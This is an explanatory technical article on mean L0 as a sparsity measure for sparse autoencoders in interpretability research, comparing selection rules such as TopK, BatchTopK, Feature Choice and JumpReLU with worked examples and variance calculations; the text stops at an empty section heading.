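# Mean L0 and the number of active latents on each token in sparse dictionaries

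## What does mean L0 measure, and what does it leave out?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few learned directions. Mean L0 is the average number of directions it uses on each token. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes and how, quote mean L0 most often as the measure of an autoencoder's sparsity and use it to compare autoencoders.

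### Activations, and the search for a sparse code

A language model splits text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, this vector begins as an embedding of the token. Each layer then reads the vector and adds its own output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The vector at one layer on one token is an activation, which is what a sparse autoencoder has to describe. Some researchers take activations from the residual stream, others from the output of a single component inside a layer.

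A single number in an activation seldom has only one meaning. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They attribute such mixtures to superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. Because there are more directions than dimensions, the directions overlap and interfere, so this works only if few concepts are present at once.

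Sparsity also makes it possible to work backward from a vector to the directions that compose it. When there are more directions than dimensions, many combinations add up to the same vector, so the vector alone doesn't determine the right one. Bricken and colleagues stress that recovery is possible only because one looks for a combination with few nonzero entries. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) remark that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be useful in its own right, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

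### Encoder, decoder and reconstruction error

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or sparse dictionary, works in two steps. The encoder turns an activation x into a code f(x) that has many more entries than x:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a learned matrix, b_enc a learned vector of offsets, and σ an activation function that sets most entries to zero. Each entry of the code belongs to one latent, and the latent is active when its entry is above zero. Its value before σ acts is its pre-activation. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

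x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec = b_dec + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

The vector d_i, column i of W_dec, is the direction of latent i, and f_i(x) is how much of it goes into the sum. Much of the literature calls latents "features". *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reserves that word for a concept a person could recognise, which a latent may or may not capture, and the distinction is worth keeping.

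Training adjusts the matrices to reduce the reconstruction error, the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖², over a very large sample of activations. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. Training must also limit the number of active latents, since otherwise the autoencoder could use them all. A count of nonzero entries gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so early SAEs instead penalized the L1 norm of the code, the sum of its values. Researchers then used the count itself to evaluate the trained SAEs.

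### The per-token count and its average

The L0 of a vector is the number of its entries that are not zero. For the activation x_t on token t, this gives the per-token count:

n_t = ‖f(x_t)‖₀ = the number of latents i with f_i(x_t) > 0

Mean L0 is the average of these counts over an evaluation set of N tokens:

mean L0 = (1/N) Σ_t n_t

Recent papers still use this average. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures sparsity with it, and *Mind the Tail* (2026), which applies SAEs to an image model, defines L₀ as the mean number of active latents per token. Writers tend to leave out the word "mean", as that symbol does, so "an L0 of 32" reads as though every token had 32 active latents.

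Mean L0 also depends on small conventions about which entries and tokens to count. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts an entry only if its size exceeds a small constant. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) averaged over 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens but left out special tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text. This exclusion can affect the mean because those tokens may have unusual counts.

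### The sparsity–fidelity frontier

Neither sparsity nor reconstruction error is enough on its own to rank dictionaries, because a dictionary can usually reach a lower error by using more active latents. Researchers therefore plot one against the other. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. For each of several SAE designs, they varied only the setting that controls sparsity and plotted fidelity against mean L0. The resulting curve is the sparsity–fidelity frontier.

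The plot of error against mean L0 shows which design has the smaller error at a given mean L0 and which needs fewer active latents for a given error. Gated SAEs use separate parts to determine which latents are active and how strongly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' main claim is that this design needs half as many active latents for comparable fidelity. In *SAEBench*, a suite of eight SAE evaluations, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) recommend training several dictionaries with mean L0 between 20 and 200. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, the share of variance explained rises steadily with L0, and deeper layers generally need a larger L0 to reach the same fidelity.

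Two measures of fidelity are in common use. Normalised squared error, or the fraction of variance unexplained, divides the reconstruction error by the error of a trivial guess:

normalised error = Σ_t ‖x_t − x̂_t‖² / Σ_t ‖x_t − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the mean activation. Zero is a perfect reconstruction, and one is no better than always answering with the mean. The other measure concerns the effect on the language model. Researchers run the model with x̂ in place of x and record how much its cross-entropy loss rises, that is, how much worse it becomes at predicting the next token:

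rise in loss = CE(model with x̂ in place of x) − CE(original model)

Some papers rescale this rise in loss and report it as "loss recovered", where 0% corresponds to replacing the activation with zeros and 100% to a perfect reconstruction. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, object that zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores high. Their own dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 recovers 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 running on its reconstructions has the same loss as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The unscaled rise doesn't depend on the zeroing baseline, though it is harder to interpret as an absolute number.

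The sparsity-reconstruction frontier has well-known weaknesses as a measure of dictionary quality. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct perfectly with one active latent per token by having a latent for every possible activation, but we would learn nothing from it. Karvonen and colleagues call the frontier "necessary but not sufficient". Their tests support this, since Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, do slightly worse on the traditional measures but much better on tests of whether separate concepts get separate latents.

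Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built toy data from known concepts and showed that, when mean L0 is below the true number of concepts present, a dictionary that blends correlated concepts reconstructs the data better than one with the correct directions. A researcher who chose between the two by reconstruction at that L0 would therefore reject the correct dictionary.

The frontier may remain in use despite all this because the alternatives are, for now, noisier. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six SAEBench evaluations and found none that separated dictionaries as clearly and stably as reconstruction error. When he trained four close variants of one design from three random seeds each, only seven of 34 metrics showed a difference between variants that he could confidently distinguish from chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

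Most of these objections concern what good reconstruction is worth. The horizontal axis has a separate difficulty, which comes from its being an average.

### A table with two sets of totals

Imagine a table with one row for every token in the evaluation set and one column for every latent. A cell holds 1 if the latent is active on the token and 0 if it is not. The total of row t is the per-token count n_t. The total of column i, divided by N, is the latent density p_i, the fraction of tokens on which latent i is active. Adding up the cells row by row or column by column must give the same number, so, writing a_ti for the cells,

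mean L0 = (1/N) Σ_t Σ_i a_ti = Σ_i (1/N) Σ_t a_ti = Σ_i p_i

Mean L0 is the sum of all the latent densities. One of the toy models of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso has five concepts, each present on 40% of inputs, so its true L0 is 5 × 0.4 = 2. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a larger synthetic benchmark, has 16,384 concepts whose frequencies add up to an L0 of 34, so the average concept is present on about 0.2% of samples. The same relationship holds for trained dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026), the dictionary has 32 of its 4,096 latents active on each token, so the average density is 32/4096, or about 0.0078. The densities of individual latents vary widely around that average, in a long-tailed distribution.

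Mean L0 therefore fixes the table's grand total divided by its number of rows, but not the individual row or column totals. Suppose that 16 latents in the 4,096-latent dictionary were active on every token, and that the other 4,080 shared the remaining 16 places on each token. Mean L0 and every row total would still be 32, but the same 16 latents would make up half of each token's list.

In real dictionaries, a few frequently active latents can account for a noticeable part of mean L0. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% of latents were active on more than 10% of tokens in dictionaries whose mean L0 was below 100. A dictionary of 131,000 latents could therefore have up to 78 such latents. Each adds at least 0.1 to mean L0, so 78 of them would add at least 7.8.

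Row totals and column totals need separate measurements. For the rows, *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) tracks the number of active latents on each input and the share of inputs on which no latent is active. For the columns, it tracks the share of latents that stay inactive for ten million consecutive tokens. At any mean L0, a dictionary could do well on the row measurements and badly on the column measurements, or the reverse.

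### Three dictionaries with the same mean L0

The rows are what a person sees when reading codes, token by token. Take three invented dictionaries, all with a mean L0 of 32.

| Dictionary | Active latents per token | Mean L0 | Standard deviation of n_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 32 on every token | 32 | 0 |
| Split | 8 on half the tokens, 56 on the other half | 32 | 24 |
| Outlier | 1 on 1% of tokens, about 32.3 on average on the rest | 32 | about 3 |

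The even dictionary activates 32 latents on every token, whether it is a comma or the last word of a difficult argument, so the number of active latents carries no information about the token. If the comma needed only ten directions, 22 extra latents are active anyway, and if the difficult word needed sixty, 28 are missing. A person reading the codes can't tell which has happened.

The split dictionary never has 32 latents active on any token. Half the tokens have 8 active latents, few enough to read through in a minute, and the other half have 56. People who sample active latents to find examples to interpret will mostly land on tokens with 56, because those tokens hold 56 of every 64 active entries. The average active entry is on a token with 50 active latents. The mean of 32 is therefore a poor guide to how much work it takes to explain a typical token, and a worse guide to how many other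 latents are active alongside a typical active latent.

The outlier dictionary looks almost exactly like the even one, except that on one token in a hundred it reconstructs the whole activation from a single latent plus the constant b_dec. Someone who checked 20 random tokens would have about an 82% chance of seeing none of these. They might matter little if they were scattered at random, but if they were all of one kind, such as the opening token of every text, the dictionary would be treating a whole class of inputs differently. Leaving those tokens out of the evaluation set would raise mean L0 only from 32 to 32.3.

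Rare tokens can distort the mean much more when their counts are high than when they are low, because a count cannot fall below zero but can rise as high as the size of the dictionary. If 1% of tokens had 1,000 active latents each, they would contribute 10 to the mean of 32, and the remaining 99% would average about 22. The published figure would then overstate the number of active latents on almost every token.

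A fixed-k dictionary, such as a TopK SAE, keeps the k largest pre-activations on every token, so every token has the same number of active latents. In a variable-count dictionary, such as a ReLU, JumpReLU or BatchTopK SAE, the number can differ between tokens, and training sets only the average. The spread can be wide. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, found one active latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. A frontier plot places both kinds of dictionary by their mean L0 and does not show this difference. It is therefore unclear what variation the average hides in real dictionaries, and on which tokens. It is also unclear whether comparing the two kinds at equal mean L0 is fair, since only one can vary the number of latents it uses from token to token.

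## What decides how many latents are active on a token?

Designs of sparse autoencoder differ mainly in their selection rule, which determines from the pre-activations which latents are active. The differences are easiest to see in an example small enough to work by hand. Take three tokens and a dictionary of four latents, A to D, with these invented pre-activations:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
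| Token 1 | 9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Token 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Token 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Token 1 has one large pre-activation and three close to zero. Token 2 has four of moderate size, and Token 3 lies in between. Suppose we want a mean L0 of 2, which means six active latents in total across the three tokens. In the formulas below, z_i is the pre-activation of latent i on a token and f_i is that latent's value in the code.

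### ReLU and the L1 penalty

Early SAEs kept every positive pre-activation and set the rest to zero:

f_i = max(0, z_i)

training loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

This rule keeps all twelve entries in the table, so the counts are 4, 4 and 4. Sparsity has to come from training, where the L1 penalty (the second term, whose coefficient λ the researcher chooses) pushes the encoder to make most pre-activations negative.

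The penalty depends on the size of the values and not on how many there are, so it also shrinks the values that stay active. In the simplest case, the decoder directions are perpendicular unit vectors and the numbers in the table are the true components of the activation along them. Using f in place of z then adds (z − f)² to the reconstruction error and λf to the penalty. The sum is smallest at f = z − λ/2, or at zero if z is below λ/2. With λ = 4.5, values above 2.25 drop by 2.25 and the rest become zero. Token 1 keeps 6.75, Token 2 keeps 2.75, 1.75 and 0.75, and Token 3 keeps 1.25 and 0.25. The counts are 1, 3 and 2, which give the mean we wanted, but every surviving value is 2.25 too small.

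Gao and colleagues measured this shrinkage in trained dictionaries by keeping the decoder and the set of active latents fixed and refitting only the nonzero values to minimize the error. The values rose on average in ReLU dictionaries but not in TopK dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues point out that the L1 penalty can also be cut in half without changing the reconstruction, by halving every value in the code and doubling the length of every decoder direction. Training therefore has to hold the directions at length one. The coefficient λ also doesn't directly control mean L0, so the researcher learns its value only by training the dictionary.

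### A budget of token–latent matches

*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) treats choosing which latents are active as a problem of allocating a scarce resource. A token and a latent "match" when the latent is active on the token. A batch of B tokens and a dictionary of F latents have B × F possible matches, of which the code may use at most M. A token can match several latents, and a latent can match many tokens.

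In the table of zeros and ones from the previous section, the problem is where to put M ones so that the reconstruction is as good as possible. Solving this exactly is hard, because the pre-activations alone don't determine how much each match would reduce the error. Ayonrinde therefore looks for the selection with the largest total pre-activation:

maximize Σ_t Σ_i S_ti z_ti, where each S_ti is 0 or 1 and Σ_t Σ_i S_ti ≤ M

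The rules that follow solve this problem under different extra limits.

**TopK** limits every row of the table to k matches, so M = kB:

f_i = z_i if z_i is among the k largest on the token, and 0 otherwise

With k = 2, TopK keeps the values 9 and 0.4 on Token 1, 5 and 4 on Token 2, and 3.5 and 2.5 on Token 3, so each token has two active latents. It therefore keeps a 0.4 on Token 1 but drops a 3 on Token 2, which is more than seven times as large.

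Strictly speaking, k is an upper limit on the number of active latents. Gao and colleagues' code also applies a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so a TopK dictionary with k = 2 would have only one active latent on a token with pre-activations of 3, −1, −2 and −4. Gao and colleagues found that the training curves with and without the ReLU were indistinguishable, because the k largest pre-activations are almost always positive for reasonable values of k. A dictionary with 32,768 latents and k = 32 reaches k as long as 32 pre-activations are positive, which is fewer than one in a thousand. Tokens with fewer than k active latents become more likely as k grows relative to the dictionary, and they lower mean L0 below k.

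**BatchTopK** drops the per-token limit. Bussmann and colleagues keep the nk largest pre-activations across a batch of n tokens, however they are distributed among the tokens. Their batches had 4,096 tokens, so at k = 32 they kept 131,072 pre-activations per batch. Ayonrinde proposed nearly the same rule at about the same time and called it Mutual Choice. In the example, the six largest entries are 9, 5, 4, 3.5, 3 and 2.5, so the counts are 1, 3 and 2. BatchTopK keeps the 3 on Token 2 instead of the 0.4 that TopK kept on Token 1.

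This makes a token's code depend on the other tokens in its batch. If we removed Token 2, the budget for the remaining two tokens would be four, and the four largest entries would be 9, 3.5, 2.5 and 1. Token 3 would then have three active latents instead of two, although its own pre-activations had not changed.

**Feature Choice**, also from Ayonrinde, limits each column by giving latent i a quota m_i. The latent is active on the m_i tokens in the batch where its pre-activation is highest. With quotas of 2, 2, 1 and 1 for latents A to D, A is active at 9 and 5, B at 4 and 2.5, C at 3 and D at 2. Tokens 1, 2 and 3 then have 1, 4 and 1 active latents. A is inactive on token 3, although its 3.5 is that token's largest pre-activation, because two other tokens fill A's quota.

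Ayonrinde limited columns to prevent "dead" latents. In large dictionaries, many latents can stop activating during training, and they then receive no gradient that would bring them back. A quota of at least one makes a latent active somewhere in every batch. He reports no dead latents in Feature Choice dictionaries, a result the quotas nearly guarantee.

The sizes of the quotas matter too. Ayonrinde compared equal quotas with quotas that follow a Zipf distribution, the pattern in which a few items are very common and most are rare:

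m_i ∝ 1 / (i + β)^α

Here i is the latent's rank by density. For dictionaries trained on GPT-2 Small, a language model from OpenAI, he estimates α at about 1.0 and β at about 6.8, so the most frequent latent gets about 129 times the quota of the thousandth. Zipf quotas recovered over 10% more of the language model's loss than equal quotas did. He trains a dictionary with Mutual Choice first, then fine-tunes it with the quotas.

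The three rules differ in which totals of the zero-one table they fix. TopK fixes the row totals, which are the per-token counts, and lets the latent densities vary. Feature Choice fixes the column totals within each batch, and therefore the densities, but lets the counts vary. BatchTopK fixes only the grand total, so the counts and the densities can both vary.

### JumpReLU and its thresholds

JumpReLU, the design that Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in *Jumping Ahead*, has no budget. Each latent has its own threshold θ_i, which training adjusts along with the encoder and decoder:

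f_i = z_i if z_i > θ_i, and 0 otherwise

training loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

An active latent adds the same amount to this penalty whether its value is 0.5 or 50, so the penalty doesn't shrink the values as L1 does. A count has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so training uses a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an artificial slope for pre-activations close to the threshold.

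If the thresholds for A to D were 4, 2, 2 and 1, JumpReLU would keep exactly the entries that Feature Choice kept, and the counts would again be 1, 4 and 1. If all four thresholds were 2.25, it would keep the same entries as BatchTopK. This follows from what a quota is. To keep the two largest entries in a column, one can cut the column anywhere between its second and third largest values. Every rule here therefore amounts to a cut-off on the pre-activations:

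| Rule | Fixed total | Cut-off | Counts in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | None | Zero | 4, 4, 4 |
| TopK, k = 2 | Latents per token, at most k | One per token | 2, 2, 2 |
| BatchTopK or Mutual Choice, k = 2 | Matches per batch | One per batch | 1, 3, 2 |
| Feature Choice, quotas 2, 2, 1, 1 | Tokens per latent in a batch | One per latent in each batch | 1, 4, 1 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 4, 2, 2, 1 | None | One learned per latent | 1, 4, 1 |

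JumpReLU's cut-offs stay fixed after training, whatever the batch contains, but the total number of active latents isn't fixed. Researchers who want a particular mean L0 therefore have to search for the λ that produces it. To get roughly 16, 32 and 64 active latents, Bussmann and colleagues used λ values of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B. Mean L0 doesn't necessarily change smoothly with λ. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU dictionaries on toy data with a true L0 of 11, a wide range of λ values gave a mean L0 close to 11.

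### The price of one more latent

The cut-offs have a natural reading in terms of optimization. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, ask what each rule assumes about the number of concepts in an activation, and to answer this they write the rules as penalties or constraints on the per-token count n_t:

- JumpReLU: add λ n_t to the loss
- TopK: require n_t = k on every token
- BatchTopK: require that the average of n_t over the batch equals k

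A Lagrange multiplier λ turns a constraint on the number of active latents into a penalty. We add λ to the loss for each active latent, and raise or lower λ until the constraint holds. TopK has a constraint for each token, so each token has its own λ. BatchTopK has one constraint for the whole batch, so all tokens in the batch share one λ. With JumpReLU, the researcher sets λ, and the number of active latents on each token follows from it.

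In the simplest case, with perpendicular directions of length one, leaving out a latent with pre-activation z adds z² to the squared error. With a penalty of λ per active latent, a latent is worth keeping only if z² is greater than λ. For Token 1 to have exactly two active latents, λ must lie between 0.09 and 0.16, the squares of 0.3 and 0.4. For Token 2 it must lie between 9 and 16, and for Token 3 between 1 and 6.25. TopK therefore keeps a second latent on Token 1, which reduces the error by 0.16, when a third latent on Token 2 would have reduced it by 9.

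Under BatchTopK, a single error-reduction threshold between 4 and 6.25 produces all three counts, and moving a slot from one token to another would not lower the total error. The total error is 14.35 for TopK, 13.76 for Feature Choice and 5.51 for BatchTopK. Real directions overlap, so these figures illustrate the argument for a common threshold but do not predict the size of the benefit in a trained dictionary. A later section examines that benefit.

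When the penalty per active latent is the same for every token, n_t is the number of latents that each reduce the error on that token by more than a fixed amount, so a high count suggests that the token needs many directions. TopK fixes the count, so differences in how many directions tokens need show up only in how much a latent must reduce the error to be active, which nobody reports.

The formula that Lubana and colleagues give for BatchTopK in their appendix doesn't quite fit this reading. They write the penalty as λ|n_t − k|, which would pull each token's count towards k from both above and below. A constraint on the batch average leads to λ(n_t − k), without the absolute value, so an extra latent adds the same penalty on a token with 3 active latents as on one with 80, which is how BatchTopK behaves. Each batch also has its own λ, so λ fluctuates somewhat over a training run.

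Lubana and colleagues also conclude that, because the penalties and constraints treat all positions in a text alike, using them amounts to assuming that the count at every position comes from the same distribution. The count is always k for TopK and has a mean of k for BatchTopK, while JumpReLU doesn't fix the mean.

### From training to use

BatchTopK needs a batch, but a person who wants to read the code of one sentence may not have one, and the code shouldn't depend on which other sentences are nearby. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the batch selection with a single threshold θ, the average over many batches of the smallest active value:

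θ = average over batches of min { f_ti : f_ti > 0 }

f_i = z_i if z_i > θ, and 0 otherwise

The result is a JumpReLU dictionary in which all latents share one threshold. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso convert their BatchTopK dictionaries in the same way. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK throughout, estimates its threshold from training-time statistics, and describes the thresholded rule as equivalent to the batch selection. Ayonrinde allows his rules to run either on whole batches, as in training, or on single tokens with an estimated threshold.

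The two forms are only approximately equivalent. In the example batch the smallest active value is 2.5. If the smallest in a second batch were 3.7, θ would be 3.1, and applying that threshold to the first batch would leave only the values 9, 5, 4 and 3.5 active. The three tokens would then have 1, 2 and 1 active latents, a mean of 1.33 instead of the k of 2. Batches of several thousand tokens differ much less than batches of three, so the gap should be small on text like the training text.

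On other text, mean L0 has no particular reason to equal k. Once θ is fixed,

mean L0 = (1/N) Σ_t (number of latents with z_ti > θ)

and this depends entirely on how large the pre-activations are. With θ = 2.25, a text made up of tokens like Token 2 would have a mean L0 of 3, and a text made up of tokens like Token 1 would have a mean L0 of 1. A TopK dictionary with k = 2 would have a mean of 2 on both. Anything that makes pre-activations larger across the board raises the count, including a longer activation vector, the subject of a later section. The k of a BatchTopK dictionary is a setting that applied to its training batches. What its mean L0 is on a given evaluation set is a matter for measurement, as it is for ReLU and JumpReLU.

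Bussmann and colleagues don't report how far the mean moves away from k under their threshold, but *Llama Scope* (2024) measured this for a closely related procedure. He, Shu and colleagues trained 256 dictionaries on Llama-3.1-8B using TopK with k = 50, then switched each dictionary to one global threshold, chosen so that 50 latents were active on average across the training distribution. The training documents were at most 1,024 tokens long. On 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens each, L0 rose from 50 to 55, and the reconstruction loss over the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data.

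They also ran the dictionaries on the instruction-tuned version of the same model, with about 4,000 chat histories. L0 did not rise noticeably, except in the two dictionaries at the last layer of the residual stream. Drift in these tests was modest, at about 10% when the documents were eight times as long and close to zero for most layers when the model and the kind of text changed. These dictionaries were trained with TopK, without a common cut-off, so a BatchTopK dictionary could drift by a different amount.

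Changing the rule after training can also affect the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues took trained TopK dictionaries and applied either a different k or a fixed threshold. When the resulting mean L0 was below the training k, the two gave the same error. Above the training k, the fixed threshold did worse than TopK, and TopK got substantially worse once the new k was well above the training k. They interpret this as a kind of overfitting to k. When they trained on the sum of two losses, one at k and a down-weighted one at 4k, the difference between the threshold and TopK nearly disappeared.

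BatchTopK dictionaries seem to be less sensitive to changes in the number of active latents. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) trained TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries with k up to 128, then varied the number of active latents at inference. BatchTopK's reconstructions kept improving between 128 and 512 active latents. The paper attributes this to the mix of counts BatchTopK already sees during training, since some tokens in each batch have far more than k active latents and others far fewer. A modest rise in mean L0 on new text would therefore probably do little harm to the reconstruction, though it would still change the reported L0.

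### Does a larger activation matter more?

All of these rules select latents by the size of their pre-activations. Ayonrinde calls the underlying assumption the Monotonic Importance Heuristic: the larger a latent's activation, the more it contributes to the reconstruction. His informal argument for it starts from decoder directions of length one, so that a latent with activation a adds a vector of length a to the reconstruction. If e = x − x̂ is the reconstruction error and d is the latent's direction, removing the latent changes the squared error by

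a² + 2a (e · d)

The first part grows with a. The second depends on how much of the remaining error points along d, but it is small whenever a is small, so a weak latent cannot make much difference. If active latents also overlap little, as one would expect when there are few of them in a high-dimensional space, a latent's importance will roughly follow the size of its activation.

The argument is weaker when directions overlap a lot. Suppose an activation is exactly 5 units along latent A plus 3 units along latent C, which is perpendicular to A. Latent B is perpendicular to C but has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with A. An encoder that measured the component along each direction would give A, B and C pre-activations of 5, 4 and 3. With k = 2, TopK would keep A and B and leave a squared error of 25, although A and C together reconstruct the activation perfectly. B's pre-activation comes entirely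 from its overlap with A. The selection rule doesn't correct for this, but a trained encoder can learn to, because its weights don't have to equal the decoder directions.

Comparing latents by size also depends on the lengths of their decoder directions. If a direction has length 3, an activation of 2 adds a vector of length 6, so comparing raw activations would understate that latent's contribution. He et al. don't hold the directions at length one during training, so they multiply each pre-activation by the length of its decoder direction before selecting the top k.

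Rules differ in how much they rely on the heuristic. TopK and BatchTopK compare activations across latents, which requires a 3 on one latent to matter more than a 2 on another. Ayonrinde notes that JumpReLU relies on a weaker form, because each latent has its own threshold and activation sizes only have to be comparable within a latent. Latent D in the example never exceeds 2. If it tracks a concept whose contribution is always small, a 2 may be a strong and unambiguous signal, but any cut-off that BatchTopK could use on this batch would exclude it. A JumpReLU threshold of 1 for D keeps it on Token 2 and drops it on the others.

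Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found some indication that a shared threshold causes this problem in practice. They projected training activations onto the decoder directions of BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. At a mean L0 of 200, most projections were close to zero, as expected if each latent stood for a single concept. At 750, most were even closer to zero, but there was also a separate group of large projections, above 10. They suspect that this L0 was too high for some latents, which were active too often, and too low for others, which were active too seldom, though the histogram of projections alone can't confirm this. Per-latent thresholds could adjust for the difference, and they think this is part of why JumpReLU dictionaries held up better than BatchTopK at high L0 in their tests.

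Ayonrinde cites mixed evidence on whether the heuristic is true. Gated SAEs rely on the weaker form only if the part that selects latents shares weights with the part that sets their strength. The versions with shared weights tend to perform better, which could mean that the heuristic is correct, or that it is a simplification that helps small dictionaries but that larger ones with more training data would do better without. He also worries about activations that are small but essential in a particular context. A ReLU dictionary can keep these, but only along with many small activations that are noise, and any rule with a cut-off above zero risks removing both.

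## How much does the count vary between tokens and along a text?

### Two published histograms

The spread is easiest to see in a histogram of the number of active latents per token. Bussmann and colleagues plotted one for a BatchTopK dictionary. The counts range from one to more than 80, as noted in the first section, with a separate peak at the low end. This peak comes from the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a marker that many models place at the start of every text. Bussmann and colleagues see the histogram as support for their view that a fixed k is too restrictive.

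Ayonrinde published a similar plot for a Mutual Choice dictionary, which selects latents in nearly the same way. This plot also has two peaks. BOS makes up the one at the lower count, about 10 latents, and most tokens lie around the other. He argues that an ideal dictionary would need only one latent for BOS, since the BOS activation is the same in every text. He scaled every activation to length one before training, so differences in vector length can't have caused the spread in his histogram.

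Both dictionaries were trained on short texts, so BOS was common. Ayonrinde cut his texts to 64 tokens, so about one token in 64 is BOS. Bussmann and colleagues used at most 128 tokens, so if every text had a BOS, it would be at least one token in 128. In texts of 1,024 tokens, the low peak from BOS would shrink to about a thousandth of the histogram, even if the count on every other token did not change.

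Neither histogram is reported with a standard deviation, and the range is a poor measure of spread because it depends only on the tokens with the most extreme counts. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries on two language models with k set to 16, 32 and 64, but they don't say which model or k their histogram shows. Whether a count above 80 is surprising depends on that k and on how much the count would vary by chance.

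### How much spread to expect by chance

In the first section's table of zeros and ones, the count n_t is the sum of the cells a_ti in row t. A cell that is 1 with probability p_i and 0 otherwise has variance p_i(1 − p_i). The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances between every pair:

Var(n_t) = Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) + 2 Σ_{i<j} Cov(a_ti, a_tj)

Cov(a_ti, a_tj) = P(latents i and j are both active) − p_i p_j

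The covariance is positive when two latents are active together more often than their densities alone would predict, and negative when they are active together less often. If all latents were active independently of one another, every covariance would be zero and only the first term would remain:

Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) = Σ_i p_i − Σ_i p_i² = mean L0 − Σ_i p_i²

This can't exceed mean L0, so at a mean of 32 the standard deviation would be at most √32, or about 5.7. If 16,384 latents all had the same density, the variance would be 31.9, so the limit is nearly exact when every latent is rare. For the three values of k that Bussmann and colleagues used, the ends of their histogram lie at these distances from the mean:

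| Mean L0 | Largest standard deviation if latents were independent | A count of 1 | A count of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 3.8 below the mean | 16 above |
| 32 | 5.7 | 5.5 below | 8.5 above |
| 64 | 8 | 7.9 below | 2 above |

(The last two columns are in standard deviations.)

If latents fired independently with a mean of 32, fewer than one token in 100 billion would have more than 80 active latents. Bussmann and colleagues trained on one billion tokens, so the upper end of their histogram would be clear evidence that latents fire together. With a mean of 64, about 2% of tokens would have more than 80 active latents by chance, so the upper end would not be evidence of this. The low counts would still be far outside the expected range, but the BOS token alone could account for them. Without knowing k, we can't tell whether the counts on ordinary tokens vary more than chance would predict.

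BOS forms a separate peak in the distribution of counts, but it adds little to the standard deviation when it is a small fraction of the tokens. Suppose that ordinary tokens have 32 active latents on average, that latents activate independently, and that BOS always has one active latent. If BOS makes up a fraction q of the tokens, the difference between the two means adds q(1 − q) × 31² to the variance. With q = 1/128, this term is about 7.4 and raises the standard deviation from 5.7 to 6.3. With q = 1/1,024, the term is 0.9 and the standard deviation stays at about 5.7.

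### What a wider spread says about latents firing together

The variance also tells us how many other latents accompany a typical active latent. Busy tokens hold more of the active entries, so the average count on the token where an active entry sits is

Σ_t n_t² / Σ_t n_t = mean L0 + Var(n_t) / mean L0

For the split dictionary in the first section, this gives 32 + 576/32 = 50, as before. If the latents were independent, the average would be at most 33, the latent itself and 32 others. With the same mean L0 and a standard deviation of 15, the average would be 39, so a typical active latent would have at least six more latents active alongside it than under independence.

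A few groups of latents that activate together could produce a spread like that. Suppose 20 latents are always active together, on 10% of tokens. They add only 2 to mean L0, but their joint count is either 0 or 20, which adds 36 to the variance. Twenty independent latents with the same density would add 1.8. The group's variance alone would exceed the total variance of a dictionary with independent latents and a mean L0 of 32.

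We can't tell from the variance why latents are active together. Their concepts might be related, as the concepts in a legal contract are. A latent for a broad concept could also be active whenever a latent for a narrower one is. Or some property of the token, such as an unusually long activation vector, could raise many pre-activations at once, even if the concepts are unrelated. To distinguish these explanations, we would have to look at which latents are active together and on which tokens.

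The count in a fixed-k dictionary doesn't vary, so the covariances between its latents must cancel the first term exactly. At k = 32, they sum to about −32 if every latent is rare. Because the number of active latents is fixed, one latent being active leaves fewer places for the others. This makes the average covariance slightly negative even if the concepts the latents represent are unrelated.

### Dense latents raise the mean but hardly the variance

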